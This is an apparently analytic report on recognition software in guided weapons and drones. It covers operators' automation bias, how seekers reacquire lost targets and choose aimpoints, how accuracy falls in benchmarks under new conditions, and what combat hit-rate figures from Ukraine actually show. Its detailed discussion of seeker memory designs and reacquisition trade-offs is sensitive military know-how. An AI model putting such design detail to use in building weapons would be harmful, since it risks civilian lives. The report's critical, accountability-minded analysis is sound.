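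The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is better established, but its cause is unclear. They scored 77% in practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, close to chance. The model controls for this difference, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulated drone-strike experiments in which random advice from a machine cut participants' accuracy by about 20%. The researchers had warned participants that the advice could be wrong, according to UC Merced's summary of the study. Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian ally than one of an enemy, so they resisted bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire.

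Studies of automation bias seem to disagree partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task. Three others tested experts on tasks from their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks. Trained weapon operators may therefore be less prone to the bias than the general public, though an operator under fire has less time to think than most of these experts had.

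More accurate software does not remove the problem. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. As the software's marks improve, operators get less practice at catching wrong ones. But when false alarms are frequent, people start to ignore the marks, including the correct ones.

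### Displays and procedures that help

Requiring operators to search for the target before they see the software's suggestion has some of the best support. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses earlier work on medical scans, where clinicians relied too heavily on computer marks, especially when the marks were there from the start rather than added after the clinician's first decision. The paper gives no overall figure for the difference. The West Point experiment also collected a first answer before giving advice, which may help explain why so few cadets followed wrong advice. With a weapon, however, an operator who has to search unaided first loses the speed that cueing was meant to provide.

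As a compromise, the software can mark an object's location without labelling it, so that the operator still has to identify it. Yeh and colleagues used roughly this kind of cue and had participants judge whether each object was friend or foe, but they did not compare these cues with labelled ones.

Some evidence, mostly from outside the military, supports showing the software's confidence. The 2022 checkpoint study cites earlier research on computer-aided detection in which displaying confidence made people less likely to fixate on marked areas. It also warns that people without training often misread such displays. Adding an explanation may not help further. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept the AI's recommendations more often, right or wrong. Teams did no better than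 when they saw only the answer and its confidence.

Changing the look of the marks has achieved less. The checkpoint study compared a soft glow, which designers hoped would be less distracting, with ordinary boxes. The glow did not improve accuracy, and the soldiers' frustration score rose from 36 without marks to 45 with the glow. In the 1998 experiment, some participants saw symbols that lined up with the landscape, while others saw symbols in fixed places on the screen. The first group noticed the nuclear device more often when it was near an uncued soldier, but the type of display made no reliable difference near a cued tank, where help was most needed.

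Telling operators how thoroughly the software has been tested changes their behaviour. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. But the researchers had decided at random whether the advice was correct, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. A manufacturer's flattering description could have the same effect. An estimate of the share of marks likely to be correct where operators are working would be more useful to them, since that share can fall from 95% to 15% with no change in the software.

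## What does recognition do after lock-on?

After the operator locks the seeker onto a target, recognition software has two remaining uses: finding the target again if the tracker loses it, and choosing the aimpoint. On many weapons nobody is watching the picture by then, so no person checks the result.

Reacquisition can change which object the weapon hits. After smoke hides the truck the operator selected, the software may lock onto a similar truck, and the weapon flies toward it just as it would toward the right one. The outcome depends mostly on what the seeker stored about the original truck beforehand and on whether its rules allow it to stop trying to reacquire the target.

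### From break-lock to a decision

The software first has to notice that it has lost the target. The usual sign is that the current picture no longer matches the stored one. This is easy to detect when smoke covers a truck all at once. Gradual obstruction is harder to notice, and a tracker may carry on with the wrong object. *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (2026) reports failures in which its own tracker followed the wrong object while the target was hidden. The tracker could sometimes pick up the target again once the obstruction had passed. The paper adds that a tracker should ideally recognise that its target is out of sight and stop adapting to whatever has taken its place.

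Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025), in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, measured the effect of a simple version of this. They worked with SAM2, a general-purpose model for following objects in video, which refreshes its memory at every frame even when it can't find the target. A short obstruction can therefore fill the memory with pictures that don't contain the target at all. When the researchers stopped SAM2 from storing such frames, the share of frames in which it followed the right object rose from 88.7% to 90.3%. The gain is small, but it came without any retraining.

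Next, the software predicts where the target should be from its last position, speed and heading. A classical seeker does this too when it coasts, but recognition software can also use the prediction to decide where to search and which candidates to weight most. The prediction gets worse the longer the target stays out of sight, because no new sightings correct it. *Tracking the Unseen* (Mohammed, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026), a study of tracking through long obstructions, explains that every common kind of predictor eventually drifts so far that its estimate no longer overlaps the target when the target reappears.

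The software then searches the area for objects of the right class. This is the same kind of detection as in aided target cueing, except that the candidates go to another piece of software instead of to an operator. That software compares each candidate with what it has stored about the target, and combines the result with the motion prediction.

The last step is to act on the comparison. The seeker can resume tracking the best candidate. If it has a working data link, it can show the candidates to the operator and wait for an answer. It can also abandon the attack, but the missile will still come down, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do in that case. A loitering munition can also keep flying and look again, as Scaleout's drone does.

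Asking the operator to identify the original target is a weaker safeguard when the candidates look alike. The operator sees them through the same camera, after the same gap, and may be no better able than the seeker to tell which truck was the original. The operator can still judge whether any of the trucks is a proper target, but choosing one on that basis is a new targeting decision.

### Three kinds of memory

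A seeker can store a picture of the chosen object, a class label such as "truck", or a learned description of that particular object, and each option makes a different mistake likely.

The stored picture is the oldest of the three. *Correlation filters for target reacquisition in trackers* (Mahalanobis, 1999), a patent assigned to the American missile maker Raytheon, describes a tracker that stores a picture of the target from the first frame after lock. The tracker compares every later frame with that picture and also searches for the target from one frame to the next. This gives some protection against slow drift, because pixels from other objects can't get into the original picture.

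A single picture of the target soon stops matching it, because the target grows in the frame as the missile approaches and may turn to show another side or warm up. Mahalanobis therefore added a set of reference images, prepared in advance and independent of the scene in front of the missile. When the match with the first frame fails, the software searches for something that fits the reference images, moves the track point there and starts tracking again. If it finds nothing, the tracker coasts and tries again on the next frame.

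Mahalanobis presented the independence of the reference images as an advantage, because clutter from the scene cannot corrupt them. But images prepared before the flight also contain nothing about which tank the operator picked. A second tank of the same type, seen from a similar angle, should match them about as well as the first. The design uses a separate memory to preserve the operator's choice, and when that memory fails, it falls back on the reference images, which can't be used to distinguish the chosen tank from its neighbour. The patent shows that a missile could have switched tanks in this way well before learned recognition was practical.

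A class label has the same limitation to a greater degree. A detector trained on many pictures of trucks tolerates changes in angle and distance far better than a stored picture does, because it ignores the differences between trucks. After break-lock, a seeker that stored only the label "truck" has nothing to distinguish the operator's truck from others except where it was last seen.

Learned instance matching is meant to recognize one particular vehicle even when its appearance changes. A neural network turns a picture of a vehicle into a list of numbers. Engineers train it to give similar lists for pictures of the same vehicle, even from different sides, and dissimilar lists for pictures of different vehicles. The seeker stores the list for the truck the operator locks onto and later compares it with the list for each candidate. FLIR's planned "push-to-learn" function seems intended to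 provide this kind of memory.

Instance matching needs visible differences between targets. *VC-FeS* (Ginige, Gunasekara and colleagues, 2026), a study of re-identification with thermal cameras, lists the vehicle features that ordinary cameras rely on as number plates, stickers, colour and shape. A thermal image has no colour and less texture, which leaves mainly shape, and vehicles of the same model share that. A change of viewpoint makes matching harder still, because the front of a truck looks little like its rear. If the seeker saw only the front before the smoke and sees only the rear afterwards, it may have almost nothing to compare.

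### Four trucks come out of the smoke

An example with invented numbers shows how much each kind of evidence contributes. An operator locks a seeker onto one truck in a group, smoke hides them all, and four trucks of the same type drive out. Truck A is close to where the original target should be by now. Based on motion alone, the software gives truck A a 0.55 probability of being the target and trucks B, C and D 0.15 each.

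Suppose the software now runs a class match. All four trucks are the same type, so they fit equally well, and the probability for truck A stays at 0.55. The detector might give truck A a score of 0.98 for being a truck. An operator, or an investigator reading the record afterwards, could easily mistake that score for 98% confidence that it is the right truck.

A class match helps the software rule out objects of other classes. If truck D turned out to be a bus, the software could rule it out, and truck A would rise to about 0.65. But a better classifier does not help distinguish between vehicles of the same type.

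Now suppose the software has instance evidence, perhaps a dented cargo bed that it saw before the smoke, and that this evidence is five times as likely if truck A is the operator's truck as if any of the others is. Assuming that the appearance and motion evidence are independent, the calculation is:

P(truck A) = (0.55 × 5) / (0.55 × 5 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 2.75 / 3.20 ≈ 0.86

That is a large improvement, but instance evidence can also mislead. If a similar dent on truck B made the evidence favour B by five to one, B's probability would rise to about 0.47 and A's would fall to about 0.34. A seeker that always chooses the most probable candidate would then attack truck B, even though B would be more likely than not to be the wrong truck.

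So far the example has assumed that the operator's truck is one of the four, but it may have stopped in the smoke or turned off behind a building. If there is a 30% chance of that, a seeker that must pick one of the four will be right at most 70% of the time, however good its matching is.

The next table includes this possibility, assuming that the evidence is no more likely when the operator's truck is missing than when it is truck B, C or D.

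| Instance evidence for truck A | Probability that A is right if the operator's truck is certainly among the four | Probability that A is right if there is a 30% chance that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| None, class match only | 55% | 39% |
| 2 to 1 | 71% | 56% |
| 5 to 1 | 86% | 76% |
| 20 to 1 | 96% | 93% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are above 70% because they describe only the engagements in which the evidence happens to point clearly at truck A. In others the evidence will be weak or will point at the wrong truck, and the average over all engagements can't exceed the 70% limit.

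Suppose the rules require 80% confidence before the seeker may resume its attack. With evidence of five to one, a seeker whose calculation allows for a missing target arrives at 76% and holds off, while one whose calculation includes only the visible trucks arrives at 86% and attacks. Both have the same camera and matching software, so a manufacturer's figure for matching accuracy would not reveal the difference. Anyone assessing such a weapon would need to check whether "none of these" is a possible output.

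A seeker that can abort an attack will sometimes do so when the target is correct, and a commander who has used an expensive missile may consider that worse than hitting the wrong target.

### How strong is instance evidence in practice?

Tests on infrared pictures give some reason for optimism when the vehicles differ from one another. Ginige and colleagues tested their method on thermal images of 50 vehicles, and the closest match was the right vehicle 84.4% of the time. Picking at random would have been right about 2% of the time. On one set of colour images their method scored 91.7% with 200 vehicles to choose from, so it did better on a larger set when it had colour. The two sets differ in other ways too, so colour may not explain the whole gap.

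Viewpoint also mattered in their results. The method compares fronts with fronts, sides with sides and rears with rears, and gives more weight to whichever face takes up more of the picture. When the researchers let it use only the largest visible face, accuracy on the thermal vehicles fell from 84.4% to 78.2%.

These figures do not apply directly to the four trucks. Ginige and colleagues say a main difficulty is that vehicles of the same model look alike, but they give no separate score for such vehicles. Their method also always returns the closest match, so the test could not measure how well it detects when the right vehicle is missing.

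*Tracking the Unseen*, which appeared in September 2026, comes closer to the full sequence of reacquisition. Mohammed and colleagues, a team at the University of Jeddah, combined a detector, a motion predictor and a re-identification model, and compared six models for the last part. They ran this comparison on OVIS, a public collection of everyday videos in which people, animals and vehicles often block one another from view. They trained the models on 80% of the labelled videos and tested them on the rest.

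The study mainly uses two measures. Multiple Object Tracking Accuracy (MOTA) starts at 1 and falls with every missed object, false detection and identity switch, which occurs when the software gives an object a different label from the one it had before. IDF1 measures how consistently each object keeps its label through the whole video, with 1 as a perfect score. The researchers also counted identity switches separately.

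| System | MOTA | IDF1 | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion and position only, on OVIS | 0.13 | 0.83 | 39 |
| Range across the six re-identification models, on OVIS | 0.44–0.48 | 0.77 | 29–39 |
| Chosen model, on staged soldier clips | 0.73 | 0.73 | 256 |
| Rival system, on staged soldier clips | 0.64 | 0.69 | 263 |

The six models' IDF1 scores range only from 0.766 to 0.773, so the choice among them seems to matter little on this footage. More surprisingly, the system without any re-identification scored higher on IDF1 than all six. Mohammed and colleagues explain that it kept stable labels on a few easy objects but failed on the ones that disappeared, which is why its MOTA was so low.

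That explanation is hard to square with the measures. IDF1 also falls when a system misses objects, so a system that misses most of what it should follow can't normally reach 0.83. The figures for the system without re-identification are identical to those from an earlier preliminary comparison in the same paper, and may come from different videos. The large rise in MOTA, from 0.13 to 0.48, is therefore weak evidence for the benefit of re-identification.

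The military part of the study is smaller than its summary suggests. The researchers tested only the chosen model and one rival system. The 64 clips, each about ten seconds long, show soldiers but no vehicles. Some came from AI video generators and others from films and websites. The researchers held back 12 clips for the test. They report that soldiers stayed out of sight for 111 to 183 frames at a time, but the clips average only about 140 frames, so either a typical soldier was hidden for most of the clip or one of the figures is wrong.

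On those 12 clips the chosen system beat its rival on both measures, but it still switched identities 256 times (about 21 per clip), compared with 263 for the rival. An error that puts a wrong label on a surveillance screen could, in a seeker, mean that the weapon has lost its target or moved to another person. Even if several soldiers in each clip share the total, 21 switches in ten seconds is far too many for a weapon that is supposed to stay with one target.

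The camera in these tests was also stationary, whereas a missile's camera moves throughout the flight. Mohammed and colleagues list camera motion as future work, along with crowded scenes, where similar-looking targets lower the system's confidence. A missile's approach to a column of identical trucks would involve both problems.

### When the target is gone, and when it comes back

Larger benchmarks of general video tracking test trackers against look-alikes more thoroughly. *MOSEv2* (Ding, Ying and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,024 videos in which the average target starts with 13.6 similar-looking objects around it. About half of the targets disappear and later return. Each tracker receives the target's outline in the first frame and must mark the same object for the rest of the video. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects how closely the tracker's outlines match those that human annotators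 prepared.

Ding and colleagues also scored trackers separately on the stretches when the target is absent, where the tracker should mark nothing, and on the stretches after the target has returned. Trackers that started from an exact outline scored between 7.8 and 34.9 after a return. A sloppy outline around the right object also loses points, so these scores aren't the percentage of targets that the trackers found again. But SAM2 scores about 90 on an older benchmark with mostly isolated objects, so poor outlines alone are unlikely to explain results this low.

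Trackers that score higher after a target returns tend to score lower while it is absent. The larger version of SAM2 scored 27.1 after targets returned and 64.5 while they were absent. A variant with added motion prediction scored 34.9 after returns but 52.4 during absences. The tracker that Videnović and colleagues built to cope with look-alikes scored 34.2 after returns and 57.2 during absences. An older tracker scored 8.1 after returns and 79.4 during absences, largely because it seldom marked anything once it had lost the target. Ding and colleagues attribute the pattern to "aggressive re-identification".

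This is the missing truck problem again. A tracker that accepts candidates more readily recovers more lost targets, but it also marks more wrong objects when the real target isn't there. A video editor can correct that second error in a few seconds, but in a weapon it means substituting another object for the target the operator chose. A manufacturer that advertises a better reacquisition rate should therefore also report how often the seeker locks onto something when its target is absent.

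Newer work suggests that the trade-off is not inevitable. *VOS-Agent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won a 2026 competition on MOSEv2 videos. It builds on SAM3, the successor to SAM2, which scored 78.9 during absences and 25.3 after a return. The system adds a second tracker for very small objects and a large language model that can interpret images. The language model describes what distinguishes the target and, when two methods disagree about where the target is, compares both candidates with the original. With these additions, the score after a return rose to 34.9, while the score during absences barely changed, at 79.1. The competition used different videos from those behind the 2025 figures, so the results are not directly comparable.

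The language model relies on features such as printed text, logos, unusual clothing and distinctive colours. Military vehicles of one type may have few of these, and a thermal camera would show even fewer. The model has 397 billion parameters, far more than a small computer in a missile could plausibly run today. The result shows that a system can get better at finding lost targets without locking onto more wrong ones, but it doesn't show that a missile seeker can do this.

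The MOSEv2 scores are a better guide to reacquisition than the results on DiDi, the look-alike collection that Videnović and colleagues put together. Their tracker seems to do much better on DiDi, following the right object in 94.4% of frames, but that figure covers entire videos, and only 40% of the targets in them ever disappear. A tracker can score well by following a visible object for a long time and still do badly in the few seconds after the object returns, which matter most for a seeker that has just lost its target.

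When objects look identical, a system can tell them apart only by watching them continuously. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cup games, in which somebody hides an object under one of several cups and shuffles them. Most open-weight AI models did no better than guessing. On videos of real games, where guessing would be right about a third of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B was right 35.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 52.3% when the researchers had it identify the right cup just after the object was hidden, then had a separate tracker follow that cup.

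This arrangement resembles an operator's lock. A person identifies the target while the evidence is good, and the tracker carries that identity forward. If the track breaks among identical objects, the tracker can't recover the target's identity from appearance.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 answered 92.5% of the same real games correctly without an outside tracker, so following identical objects is no longer beyond AI. But the cups stay largely in view during the shuffle, so the model can watch them move. It can't watch four identical trucks inside a cloud of smoke. A stronger model might make better use of the trucks' speed and spacing before and after the smoke hides them, but it can't recover what the camera didn't record. A second sensor that sees through the smoke would probably help more than better recognition.

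### Choosing where on the target to strike

Recognition can also change where on an object the weapon strikes. Contrast and correlation trackers store nothing about an object's parts. To aim at a chosen part, the software needs a model of the object, meaning some stored account of its shape and of where its parts lie, and it has to work out how the object in the picture is turned. It can then find the part even when the part itself is faint or small in the frame.

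The outline matching that Licata described for large buildings is a simple model of this kind. A network trained to label an object's parts is a newer one. Both depend on the software identifying the object correctly, because the wrong model puts the aimpoint in the wrong place.

An operator can supply the same knowledge without any model in the software. *Aimpoint bias for terminal homing guidance*, a US government invention registered in 1988, describes a missile that sends its picture back to the operator over a data link. One set of cross hairs shows where the tracker is aiming, and the operator moves a second set to the preferred spot. On the operator's command, the tracker drops its old point and follows the small patch of picture around the second cross hairs. The operator can repeat this until the missile arrives.

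The inventors wanted a person to select the aimpoint because trackers did it badly. At long range the target is only a point, and its parts become visible late in the flight, when it fills enough of the picture. They wrote that selecting an aimpoint automatically as the target grew had proven "very difficult" against many targets and backgrounds. In their solution, the operator gave the tracker only a position in the picture, so the tracker gained no other information about the target.

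The system that Meyer, Ebert and Leonard describe in *Systems and Methods for Optimizing the Aimpoint for a Missile* (2011), a Boeing patent, falls between these two approaches. They found manual correction slow and coarse, and noted that a pilot usually had to repeat it. Their software compares the missile's video with a library of images of the planned target, seen from various distances and angles. It finds the target and places the cursor on an aimpoint that the library specifies. The pilot can accept the suggestion or move the cursor, and moving the control stick overrides the software at once.

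That arrangement keeps a person in the decision, but it has the same weakness as any suggestion that people approve under time pressure. Meyer and colleagues point out that the recognition software can run in the launch equipment on the aircraft, separate from the missile, so the missile itself needs no new certification. A missile of this kind could gain assisted aimpoint selection without any changes to the missile.

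### When a new aimpoint means a new target

Moving the aimpoint changes the target only if the new point is on something the operator did not choose. This rule is easy to apply to a lone truck on an open road, but harder to apply in three other situations.

Vehicles may stand so close together that they overlap in the picture. If the software draws one outline around two parked trucks, it can move the aimpoint from one to the other and record only a small correction. That shift may be no longer than an ordinary adjustment on a single large vehicle, so distance alone is a poor test of whether the aimpoint has moved to another vehicle.

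A seeker can also select the wrong object and then aim at it accurately. If it locks onto the wrong truck, truck B, after the smoke, the aimpoint software can still correctly find the intended part of that truck. Accuracy in hitting the intended part is therefore no evidence that the weapon hit the intended object.

The hardest cases are large targets with many parts, because people may disagree about what the operator chose. An operator who locks onto one end of an apartment block may have meant the whole building or only that end. Moving the aimpoint thirty metres along the block could put a different family in danger, whereas moving it a metre on a truck rarely changes who is at risk. The same question arises with the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, where the propane tanks were merely an aimpoint if the target was the whole gas station.

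Videnović and colleagues make a similar distinction for trackers in general. They separate look-alikes outside the target, such as a second truck, from repeated patterns within it, such as a row of identical windows when the tracker is following only one of them. Confusion within the target mainly makes the tracker less precise, while a look-alike outside it can draw the tracker away permanently. But the distinction applies only after somebody has decided where the target ends. For the apartment block, a slip from one window to the next could count as either kind of confusion.

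Designers could settle part of this at lock by having the operator confirm an outline of the target as well as a point. The software could then treat any aimpoint outside that outline as a new target, which it may not attack without a new decision. An operator who uses a data link to move the cross hairs to another vehicle also changes the target, but there a person has made the new choice. The outline would not solve the smoke problem, because after break-lock the software still has to decide which truck the outline belongs to.

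## How often does learned recognition get the target wrong?

Aided target cueing, reacquisition and aimpoint selection all depend on software recognising objects in an image. In published tests, the software makes almost no mistakes when the test images come from the same place and range as its training images, but its scores often fall by half or more when the place, range or viewing angle changes. Armies have not published comparable figures for combat. The hit rates reported from Ukraine mostly measure whether a drone reached something, so they are weak evidence of whether software recognised it correctly.

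### Four kinds of error

Recognition software can miss a target, for example by leaving a truck unmarked. Before lock, the operator may still spot the truck unaided. If the software misses the truck after break-lock, the seeker can't reacquire it and may lock onto something else.

The software can also mark something that isn't a target, such as a bush. An operator can reject a bad mark, but a seeker searching alone after break-lock may steer into the marked object. The software can name the wrong class, such as calling a bus a truck. It can also assign high confidence to a kind of object that wasn't in its training data, so that a seeker attacks a combine harvester as a tank.

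A single accuracy figure doesn't show these differences. Suppose two programs each classify 100 tanks, 100 trucks and 100 buses. The first labels 15 tanks as trucks and 15 trucks as tanks, and gets every bus right. The second gets every tank and truck right but labels 30 buses as trucks. Both are 90% accurate, but if trucks are targets, only the second would send missiles at buses.

Boone and Steinberg (1988), in *Signal Processing for Missile Guidance*, used a fuller record called a confusion matrix, which sets every real class against every answer the software can give. If P(i, j) is the chance that the software answers i when the object is really j, then average accuracy over n classes is:

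average accuracy = [P(1, 1) + P(2, 2) + … + P(n, n)] / n

The formula leaves out all the mistakes, which are the entries where i and j differ. Boone and Steinberg wanted to count some mistakes as worse than others but had no way to set the weights, so they used the average.

### Why a few ships were hard to tell apart

Boone and Steinberg worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory on missiles that would have to pick out the most valuable of several warships. They called this "surprisingly difficult", even though the sea is fairly plain and every ship belongs to a short, known list.

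Ships were hard to recognize because the same ship could look very different from moment to moment. The radar seekers of the time measured how strongly a ship reflected at each distance from the missile, and this one-dimensional profile changed substantially within 16 seconds as the ship moved. A ship seen from the side also had few points to compare, because it extends only a short distance along the radar's line of sight.

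Infrared cameras also had conflicting requirements for pixel size. Coarse pixels about the size of the target detect a faint ship soonest, but identifying the ship takes pixels much smaller than the target. Boone and Steinberg were already trying neural networks and thought they might do very well in some cases, but drew no firm conclusions. They also described a sensible test, training software on one view of a ship and measuring how quickly its accuracy falls as the view changes. Modern recognition software still does badly on tests like this.

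### Half a kilometre further away

In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) tested a modified commercial-style detector on infrared videos that the US Army had filmed in a desert. The Army filmed each vehicle for a minute as it drove in a 100-metre circle, by day and by night, at ranges from 1 to 5 km. The researchers used footage of a T-72 tank, a wheeled armoured vehicle, a pickup and an SUV.

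The researchers mainly measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the software misses vehicles, marks something that isn't a vehicle, or gives a vehicle the wrong name. It isn't the percentage of vehicles that the software gets right. The software scored 99.6 when the researchers trained and tested it at ranges of 1 to 2.5 km, but the same software scored 37.7 when they tested it at 3 km. The original detector, without their modifications, fell to about 26 at 3 km.

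The high score came from a very easy test. The training and test images came from the same videos, so they showed the same vehicles in the same places at the same time of day. At 30 frames per second and 10 miles an hour, a vehicle moves only about 15 cm between frames. If the researchers divided the frames at random, nearly every test image was almost identical to one in the training set.

The 3 km test also used the same desert and vehicles, so only the extra distance lowered the score to 37.7. An unfamiliar place could lower it further.

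At 3 km, the software missed the T-72 in about 38% of the images that contained it. About 70% of the boxes it labelled "T-72" were correct, but only 28% of those it labelled "pickup" were. These figures don't show how many of the wrong boxes were on other vehicles and how many were on empty ground, and Safdar and colleagues list the lack of a false-alarm comparison among their limitations. The four vehicles appeared about equally often in the images, so on a road with few tanks, a smaller share of the "T-72" boxes would be correct.

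A missile's camera captures many frames, so the software gets repeated chances to recognize the tank. But whatever hides the tank in one frame is usually still there in the next, so the chance of missing it in five frames running is higher than the 0.38⁵, or about 0.8%, that independent misses would give.

A missile also flies toward its target, so a vehicle that is too small to recognise at 3 km soon looks large enough. This helps a seeker reacquire a target late in the flight, but not an operator who needs the marks before launch or a seeker that has already turned toward something else.

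### New places, new cameras

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, removed the overlap between training and test data more thoroughly. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), they trained a detector on infrared drone footage from three collections and tested it on two others. The detector only had to find vehicles, not classify them. It scored 50.8 mAP on a collection that resembled the training footage and 25.6 on one filmed from much lower down, where vehicles look larger and appear from a different angle.

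*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a second TNO study, tested how well a general-purpose vision model with no extra training could name the type of military vehicles that people had already found. The researchers used 289 pictures from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, a spread the researchers attribute to video quality. An army that had tested the model only on the first two videos would have expected it to be right more than 80% of the time.

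They also explain why testing rarely finds every weakness. Engineers can check hand-written software rule by rule, but a trained model has no list of rules to check, and nobody can show it every possible picture. Testers instead look for patterns in its failures, such as trouble with snow or partly hidden vehicles, which takes a lot of manual work.

Many small drones use openly available recognition software. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames recorded at military sites in France and Norway. The footage was never public, so the detectors could not have learned from it. They only had to find people and vehicles, and the best scored 29.3 out of 100. For small objects seen from the air, no detector reached 10 on a stricter measure.

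Those scores make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. Some lost points because their box left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters for telling whether a tank is there. The team, which included several arms makers, still concluded that training on military images remains crucial.

Testing a detector on a different dataset from the one it was trained on doesn't always lower its accuracy. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared detectors that look for drones in thermal images. On two collections, detectors trained elsewhere beat the ones trained on that collection, for example by 0.76 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another pairing of training and test collections, the detectors scored below 0.1. A far larger change in the images can make a detector much less accurate. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), one detector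 found 70% to 93% of targets in three common collections but only 30% in satellite images of tiny ships. The share of pixels it marked wrongly rose from at most 0.02% to almost 6%.

### Recognising the background

Software can score well without recognising the vehicle. Shaya (2026) tested this in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* using radar images, which differ from infrared ones but pose the same problem. On a standard collection of images of ten military vehicles, a network identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1% of images. When Shaya trained and tested it on the same images with the vehicle blanked out, it still got 73.3% right from the surrounding ground, compared with 10% for guessing.

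On a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicles, the network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the places in its training set but only 22.8% on images from new places. Covering the background raised the second score to 30.8%, so the background accounted for only part of the gap.

The Army's desert videos could have the same weakness. Each shows one vehicle during one minute, so the temperature of the ground or the position of the shadows might reveal which vehicle it is. A test with the vehicles blanked out would show whether the background alone is enough to identify them.

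Shaya also varied how steeply the radar looked down. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. With a single training angle, accuracy at that angle was 83% to 89%. A missile that dives on its target passes through a range of angles, though recognition from infrared images may be more or less sensitive to angle than recognition from radar.

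| Test | Task | Best conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and colleagues | Find and name four vehicles in infrared | 99.6 mAP at trained ranges | 37.7 mAP at 3 km |
| Eker and colleagues | Find vehicles in infrared, unseen collections only | 50.8 mAP on similar footage | 25.6 mAP on less similar footage |
| Alblas and colleagues | Name vehicles that people had already found | 88% on one video | 45% on another |
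| Shaya | Name 40 vehicles in radar images | 96.8% in trained places | 22.8% in new places |

The tasks and measures differ, so only the comparison within each row means much.

### Objects the software has never seen

Many recognition programs turn raw scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

confidence in class i = e^(score for i) / (sum of e^(score) over every class the software knows)

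The percentages always add up to 100, so they only show how the known classes compare with one another. Suppose the software knows tanks, trucks and cars, and a combine harvester gets raw scores of 1 for tank, −2 for truck and −2 for car, which gives 91% confidence in "tank". A real tank might score 6, 3 and 3, which also gives 91%, although it fits the class much better. A seeker allowed to attack anything above 80% could attack both.

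In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024), researchers trained a network on five types of military vehicle in radar images and then showed it other types. The network's confidence did not reliably distinguish the types it had been trained on from the new ones. The paper also warns that a method that detects one set of unknown objects may fail on another. *OSAD* (2024), a study of aircraft detection, cites earlier work in which most detectors were overconfident when they labelled unknown objects as known types.

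Shaya found something similar with a less extreme gap. The network's training images included 30 vehicles at a steep angle, but showed ten others only from 45 degrees lower. When tested on those ten at the steep angle, the network misidentified 89.5% of the images as one of the 30. If it had guessed at random, 75% of its wrong answers would have been among those 30. Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications, but the experiment did not record how confident the network was.

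The network did much better on the 30 vehicles it had seen from that angle, with 68.6% accuracy. A tester who used only those vehicles would miss the lower accuracy on the other ten. For a missile, engineers are most likely to leave out civilian vehicles, since nobody intends to attack them.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most widely available combat figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The report says that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures are based on interviews with Ukrainian military officials and drone makers rather than a published count of flights, and the makers benefit if the improvement looks large.

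A hit here means the drone landed within a "reasonable impact radius". CSIS explains that the drone is likely to hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point. This standard is sensible for an army that wants to stop tanks, but too loose to show which of two neighbouring vehicles the drone struck.

The comparison is also weak evidence about recognition. The software CSIS describes takes over after the operator has confirmed the target, and much of its advantage is that it keeps steering when jamming cuts the radio link, which a simple pixel lock can also do. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, so it would multiply their success rate by about 1.4 to 2.7.

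The two rates also may not count the same flights. If the lower rate includes every drone launched and the higher one includes only those that got close enough to lock on, part of the gain comes from leaving out the early losses.

Another developer, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years, called the technology "raw" in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The manufacturer said the drones had trouble homing on moving targets and their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat. Different cameras might explain the gap. Both accounts are from 2025, so neither establishes what the drones of late 2026 can do.

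Even an accurate hit rate would not show how many drones struck the intended target. Suppose that out of 100 drones, 60 hit the vehicle the operator chose, ten hit a neighbouring vehicle, five hit a decoy and the rest miss. The hit rate is 75%, but only 60% of the drones hit the chosen vehicle. The Maverick's 88% hit rate over North Vietnam likewise does not show how many missiles struck the intended target.

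A filmed explosion doesn't show what the operator meant to hit or how much damage it did. *Spiking The Guns* (2024), from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions Russian Lancet strikes that hit artillery without damaging it. One Ukrainian officer had seen his own gun "destroyed" online several times, though it still worked.

### The Lancet that hit debris

One video seems to show recognition failing in combat. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage published in late January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, turn away at the last moment and strike a pile of debris.

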